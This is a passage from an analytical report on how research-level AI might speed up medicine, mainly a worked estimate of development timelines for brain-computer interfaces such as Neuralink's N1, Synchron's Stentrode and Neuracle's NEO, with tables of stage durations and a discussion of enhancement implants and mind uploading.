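The forecasts for single drugs are easy to check because delays in a trial soon become obvious. The last two forecasts are vaguer. People could still argue in 2036 about whether Amodei's "could help cure" had come true, and Hassabis said only that he didn't see why it couldn't happen. Both men raise money on the promise of AI, and Hassabis has already missed a much easier target, the date of Isomorphic's first trial. Sam Altman of OpenAI was even vaguer in September 2025, when he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer. AI data centers now use about three times that much power, though nobody has devoted ten gigawatts to cancer.

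Amodei conceded in 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", but he expects many treatments that work really well to appear soon "out of the blue". This prediction is easier to check than a promise of cures, because such treatments would have unusually large effects in phase II trials.

If the forecast that AI will help cure most diseases by September 2036 is right, there should also be evidence of it well before then. A drug that takes the median 8.3 years from first human dose to approval would have to enter trials by about May 2028. Imatinib, one of the fastest drugs on record, took just under three years, and a drug that matched it could start trials as late as 2033. So if few strong candidates for the major diseases are in trials by the end of 2028, the forecast will depend on trials becoming much faster than they are today.

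## Neural interfaces: a worked estimate

Neural interfaces record from the nervous system or stimulate it. Cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear, have been on sale since the 1980s. The newest interfaces let paralyzed people use a computer or speak by trying to move. Developing such an implant takes new hardware, animal tests, brain surgery and years of follow-up, so it faces nearly every limit that slows the development of drugs and machines. The histories of existing devices suggest that development takes about 15 years. Research-level AI with automated testing might cut that to about 11 years, and much shorter trials and reviews might cut it to about six.

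### How brain signals become speech

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An electrode next to a neuron can pick up that neuron's pulses, while one on the surface of the brain picks up the combined activity of thousands. A chip amplifies the signals and passes them to a computer, where a program called a decoder turns them into commands. To train the decoder, researchers ask the user to try to make particular movements or say particular sentences, and the program learns which pattern of activity goes with each.

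AI has already made decoders much better. Casey Harrell lost the ability to speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk for 12 hours at a stretch through an implant from BrainGate, an academic trial. The decoder estimates which speech sounds he is trying to make, and a language model picks the words that fit them best. BrainGate first put electrodes of this type into a person in 2004, so much of the improvement since then has come from software.

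Better software can even make up for failing hardware, though it can't recover a signal that the electrodes don't pick up. Within weeks of Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, most of its electrode threads had pulled out of the patient's brain. The company rewrote the decoder, and the patient was soon controlling a cursor faster than before.

### Where the field stands

| Device and company | Position of the electrodes | Electrodes | Status in early December 2026 |
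|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, Neuracle | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | Approved in China |
| N1, Neuralink | Inside the brain's outer layer | 1,024 | Permission for a US pivotal trial |
| Stentrode, Synchron | Inside a large vein at the top of the brain | 16 in the first version | Recruitment paused |
| Connexus, Paradromics | Inside the brain's outer layer | 421 | Early feasibility study |
| Layer 7, Precision Neuroscience | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |

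China approved NEO in March 2026. Neuracle developed it with Tsinghua University for people paralyzed by a spinal injury in the neck, who use it to grip objects with an air-powered glove. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff report from a US commission on biotechnology and security, describes China as the first country to approve this kind of implant for commercial use. The United States has none on the market. Precision's April 2025 clearance covers only temporary use, such as mapping a patient's brain around the time of an operation.

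Neuralink announced on November 25, 2026 that the FDA had permitted LINK, the first American pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface, in people with ALS. The announcement didn't give the trial's size or length, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. More than 30 people have received the company's device so far. The earlier studies were small. *Precise Robotically Implanted Brain-Computer Interface*, Veeva's copy of a registry entry, lists 15 participants for the first one, PRIME. Veeva also lists seven in Britain (*GB-PRIME*), ten in the United Arab Emirates (*UAE-PRIME*) and six in a study of speech (*VOICE*).

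Paradromics completed its first long-term implant in June 2026, seven months after the FDA permitted the study. The participant now sends text messages and makes phone calls with a synthesized voice. In October, the FDA dropped a rule that participants had to live within a four-hour drive of one of the study's three hospitals, which should make recruitment easier.

Synchron shows how quickly a schedule can slip. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company planned to start a pivotal trial that year, with $200 million of new funding. On November 12, Synchron paused recruitment for a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead, the cable between the electrodes and the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company had found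 no danger to patients and that the FDA hadn't asked for the pause. The problem occurred even though Synchron had raised $345 million in all and worked with Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI.

### How long earlier devices took

| Device | Project or company began | First person | Approval | Years to first person | Years from first person to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | – | 1957 | 1984 | – | 27 |
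| NeuroPace's epilepsy implant | 1997 | 2004 | 2013 | 7 | 9 |
| Stentrode | 2012 | 2019 | None yet | 7 | 7 so far |
| Connexus (long-term use) | 2015 | 2026 | None yet | 11 | Less than 1 so far |
| N1 | 2016 | January 2024 | None yet | 7.5 | 3 so far |
| NEO | Unclear | October 2023 | March 2026 | – | 2.4 |

NEO's starting date is unclear because Neuracle, founded in 2011, also makes other equipment, and much of the research took place at the university. BrainGate is missing from the table because it is still a research project 22 years after its first human implant. Cyberkinetics, the company that tried to sell the technology, couldn't raise enough money to continue after 2009.

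Neuralink's history is the best starting point for an estimate, because its electrodes go inside the brain and it has never been short of money. The company took 7.5 years to reach its first patient. The time from then to approval is partly a forecast, which assumes that the LINK trial starts in early 2027, takes a year to recruit and follows each person for two years. The two-year figure comes from AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary. The forecast also allows six months to prepare the application and 18 months, the upper end of NSCEB's range, for the FDA to review it. Approval would then come in early 2032, eight years after the first patient and 15.5 years after the company began.

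The eight years are close to the 8.1 years in Sertkaya and colleagues' model for the same part of an average complex implant's development. Neuralink's 7.5 years of work before the first patient, however, exceed the model's estimate of five. The longer time may be typical of brain implants, or it may reflect one company's difficulties.

### Three cases for research-level AI

The table divides those 15.5 years into stages and then adds improvements one at a time. Only the total time before the first patient comes from the historical record. Its division into stages and all the savings are assumptions.

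| Stage | Kind of work | Without research-level AI | Faster thinking | Also automated design and testing | Also shorter trials and faster permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | Thinking | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prototypes, on the bench and in animals | Rounds | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 4 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Final animal study | Rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permission and preparation for the first patient | Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
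| Feasibility study | Human follow-up | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Recruiting for the pivotal trial | Human trials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Following the last patient | Human follow-up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Preparing the application | Thinking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FDA's review | Review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Production line | Manufacturing | Overlaps with trials | Overlaps | Overlaps | Overlaps |
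| **Total years** | | **15.5** | **13.7** | **11** | **6.2** |
| **Speed-up factor** | | **1** | **1.1** | **1.4** | **2.5** |

Making the thinking almost instant saves less than two years, because engineers still have to build each prototype, implant it in an animal and see how the brain reacts.

Automated design and testing saves almost another three years. AI could reject designs that would overheat or break, and robots could assemble and test electrodes around the clock, so five rounds might be enough, rather than eight. Each round would still take about three months, because scar tissue takes weeks or months to form and settle around a new electrode.

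The supply of animals could also limit how many designs companies test at once. NSCEB reports a shortage of research monkeys in the United States, just as the government is trying to reduce animal testing. According to AiSeek, roughly 1,500 animals have died in Neuralink's experiments since 2018, including about 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. If AI produced ten times as many promising electrodes, laboratories would need either many more animals or a better substitute.

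Shorter trials and faster permission save the most time, nearly five years. Some of the assumptions have precedents. The main safety results in Neuralink's PRIME study cover the 12 months after surgery, according to Syfrah, which reproduces the registry entry. Eighteen months is therefore enough for a small feasibility study if all the patients join within the first six months. ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling* describes another five years of data collection, but Neuralink got permission for its pivotal trial long before those years were over, so long-term monitoring can run alongside later stages.

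Recruiting within six months also seems possible. Mass General Brigham's *The Sean M. Healey & AMG Center for ALS Announces Completion* (2026) reports that an ALS drug trial enrolled 250 people in less than five months. Brain surgery is harder to agree to than a drug, and fewer hospitals can perform it, but a pivotal trial of an implant would probably need fewer participants.

The savings in follow-up and review are the least certain, because they depend on the FDA accepting one year of data instead of two and reaching a decision in six months.

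### China's faster route

Neuracle took NEO from its first patient to approval in 2.4 years, when no research-level AI existed. The same steps take 3.6 years in the fastest case above. If an American company needed the usual 7.5 years to reach its first patient but then moved as quickly as Neuracle, its implant would take 9.9 years in total. That is about a year less than the estimate for instant thinking and automated testing with ordinary trials.

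This is strong evidence that human trials of an implant can be much shorter than usual, but weaker evidence about implants like Neuralink's. NEO has only eight electrodes, and they rest on the membrane outside the brain, so they don't damage or scar brain tissue. Closing a glove is also a simpler task than producing speech. A regulator could reasonably ask for longer follow-up for a device that puts a thousand electrodes into the brain.

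American patients would also have to wait for insurance coverage, since Medicare doesn't yet pay for implants of this kind. NSCEB describes a US program announced in April 2026 that could cut the time between approval and national coverage from about a year to as little as two months. It recommends including neural interfaces in the program.

### The cost of a redesign

The next table starts from the fastest case and removes one saving at a time, to show which assumption matters most. The last row adds a setback instead.

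| Change to the fastest case | Total years |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.2 |
| FDA's review takes 18 months | 7.2 |
| Pivotal trial follows patients for two years | 7.2 |
| Feasibility study takes three years | 7.7 |
| Thinking takes as long as before | 8.0 |
| Prototypes still need eight rounds of six months | 9.0 |
| The device fails in its first patients and needs a redesign | 9.2 |

The saving on prototypes matters most. If a device fails, the company loses even more time, because it has to build a new prototype (0.25 years), repeat the final animal study (1 year), get permission again (0.25 years) and run another feasibility study (1.5 years), which adds three years. Without research-level AI, the same setback would add 5.5 years and bring the total to 21. A company that used AI to avoid a redesign, and also got all the other savings, would therefore finish in less than a third of those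 21 years.

NSCEB reports that many implants fail after their first year, often because the signal deteriorates or because mechanical problems shorten the battery's life. Scar tissue around an electrode can push neurons too far away to record, and moisture can get through the seals and damage the electronics. Accelerated aging tests can catch the moisture damage but not the scarring.

The evidence on long-term durability is encouraging but thin. One of Synchron's ten first-generation patients has used the device for more than five years, and Huxiu reports that signals stayed stable over 12 months. In October 2026, Paradromics announced more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep. Even if recordings failed within that time in 70% of animals, they would last in both sheep about one time in 11. The sheep also received only electrode modules like those in the Connexus, so the result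 doesn't test the whole device.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), a review of the published evidence, found that studies were small, sometimes counted the same patients twice, and rarely included devices that surgeons had removed and examined. Tu concludes that no design can yet be considered generally safe. AI can't learn why implants fail in people if hardly anyone has examined the failed ones. If companies shared every failed device and recording, AI models could start to predict failures before surgery, but the data would still accumulate only as fast as implants age.

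As with drugs, trying several designs at once makes an early success more likely. If each design that reached a feasibility study had the 29% chance of approval in Sertkaya and colleagues' model, and the chances were independent, five designs would give an 82% chance of at least one approval and ten would give 97%. But the chances aren't fully independent, since scarring could make every design that puts wires into the brain fail.

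### When the savings would reach patients

If research-level AI arrived at the end of 2029, a project that started then would win approval in mid-2045 at today's pace. Faster thinking and automated testing would bring approval forward to the end of 2040, and adding shorter trials and reviews would bring it forward to early 2036.

Devices already in trials would gain much less. On the schedule assumed above, Neuralink would finish following its pivotal-trial patients in early 2030. By then AI could speed up only the application and the review, which could move approval from early 2032 to the second half of 2030.

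Neuralink has been more optimistic. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that it had told investors to expect US approval in 2029. That is possible if the FDA accepts one year of follow-up. A trial that started in January 2027 and finished recruiting within six months would have its one-year data by the middle of 2028. With three months to prepare the application and a year for review, approval would come in October 2029. But the company's forecasts have been wrong before. In 2019, its founder, Elon Musk, hoped to put an implant in a person by the end of 2020, but that took three years longer.

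### Implants for healthy people

Musk founded Neuralink partly so that people could keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. Contrary Research reports that once the technology has proved safe in patients, the company plans to explore voluntary implants that improve healthy people's physical or mental abilities.

Such an implant would need to do much more than today's. By 2023, the best speech implants produced 60 to 80 words a minute. That would transform the life of someone who can't speak, but it is only about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so a healthy person would gain nothing from it. To be useful to a healthy person, the implant would probably have to exchange information with far more neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread pushed into the brain displaces tissue, so engineers can't simply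 keep adding threads.

The patent describes another approach, in which researchers would grow neurons outside the body and place them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow inward and form connections. Electrodes or a camera would read the added cells' activity, and light would stimulate them. Two of the inventors left to found a rival company in 2021, so the idea is at least about five years old. The approach could avoid some of the damage that wires cause, but researchers would have to show that the cells survive, connect usefully and don't form tumors, all of which takes time to observe.

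Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, wants to use molecules that interact with neurons, along with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain, to avoid implanting anything in brain tissue. When the company announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, OpenAI, one of the investors, wrote that AI would speed up research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering. AI could plausibly speed up designing molecules and interpreting noisy signals. But Merge has published no human results, and putting new molecules into people's brains would require the same kind of safety testing as a drug.

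Safety would be a bigger obstacle for healthy users than for patients. Even if none of 30 patients had suffered a particular serious complication, its true rate could be as high as one in ten. Surgery to implant deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease, causes bleeding with symptoms in roughly 1% of patients. Someone who can't move or speak may accept that risk, but few people would accept it to use a computer faster. As with a drug, ruling out a harm that affects one person in 1,000 would require about 3,000 volunteers. If 30 hospitals each operated on one volunteer a week, the operations would take almost two years.

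A trial in healthy people would also have no disease to measure. A trial in paralyzed patients can count how many regain the ability to communicate. For healthy people, the company and the regulator would first have to agree on what benefit justifies brain surgery, such as how much faster someone can write or learn. The FDA does approve some devices for people who aren't ill. In 2006 it approved silicone breast implants based on three to four years of trial data, and required each of the two manufacturers to follow about 40,000 women for ten years afterward. A brain implant would probably need at least as much evidence before approval.

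| Stage | Years without research-level AI | Years with all three improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.1 |
| Prototypes | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 |
| Final animal study | 2 | 2 |
| Permission for human tests | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trials in patients who need the device | 5 | 3 |
| Implanting 3,000 healthy volunteers | 2 | 1 |
| Following the last volunteer | 5 | 3 |
| Application and review | 2 | 0.6 |
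| **Total** | **25** | **12** |

These figures are much rougher than those for a medical implant, because nobody has developed a product like this. Faster thinking alone would cut development time from 25 years to 22.7, and automated testing would cut it further to 18.7. As with the medical device, the biggest savings come from shortening the human trials, in this case from 12 years to seven.

Some healthy people could get an implant much sooner. American doctors can use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, although the manufacturer can't advertise it for those purposes. A few wealthy volunteers might also travel to a country with looser rules. Neither route would show that enhancement was safe enough for widespread use.

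### Other estimates, and mind uploading

A published estimate from 2022 is broadly consistent with these figures. According to that estimate, concerted effort could make some neurotechnologies already in animal or human tests useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years (between 2032 and 2042), for example by recording how people make moral judgments. This goal was easier to reach than approval, since a few research volunteers would be enough, but the estimate also included no help from research-level AI. The estimate for widespread use was much longer, averaging about 30 years from the first demonstration in people.

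NSCEB is more pessimistic about medical treatments in general, reporting that new treatments for neurological conditions take an average of 11.1 years to reach approval and have only a 5.9% chance of getting there from phase I. The underlying figures are for drugs, which fail more often than implants, so they are a poor guide to how long an implant would take. Every total in the tables above is for a project that succeeds, so none accounts for the risk of failure.

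In his 2024 essay, Amodei, who built neural probes as a neuroscientist, describes four ways AI could speed up neuroscience, including better tools for measuring and changing neural activity. He thinks the four together could cure or prevent most mental illness within five to ten years of powerful AI. He considers mind uploading, or copying a person's brain into software, almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond that period.

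A rough calculation supports him on the timing. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. Going from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain takes about 26 doublings, or more than 180 years at that pace. If AI sped up progress tenfold, it would still take about 18 years. Researchers might avoid recording from living neurons by scanning a preserved brain, but they would then have to work out how each cell behaved from its structure alone.
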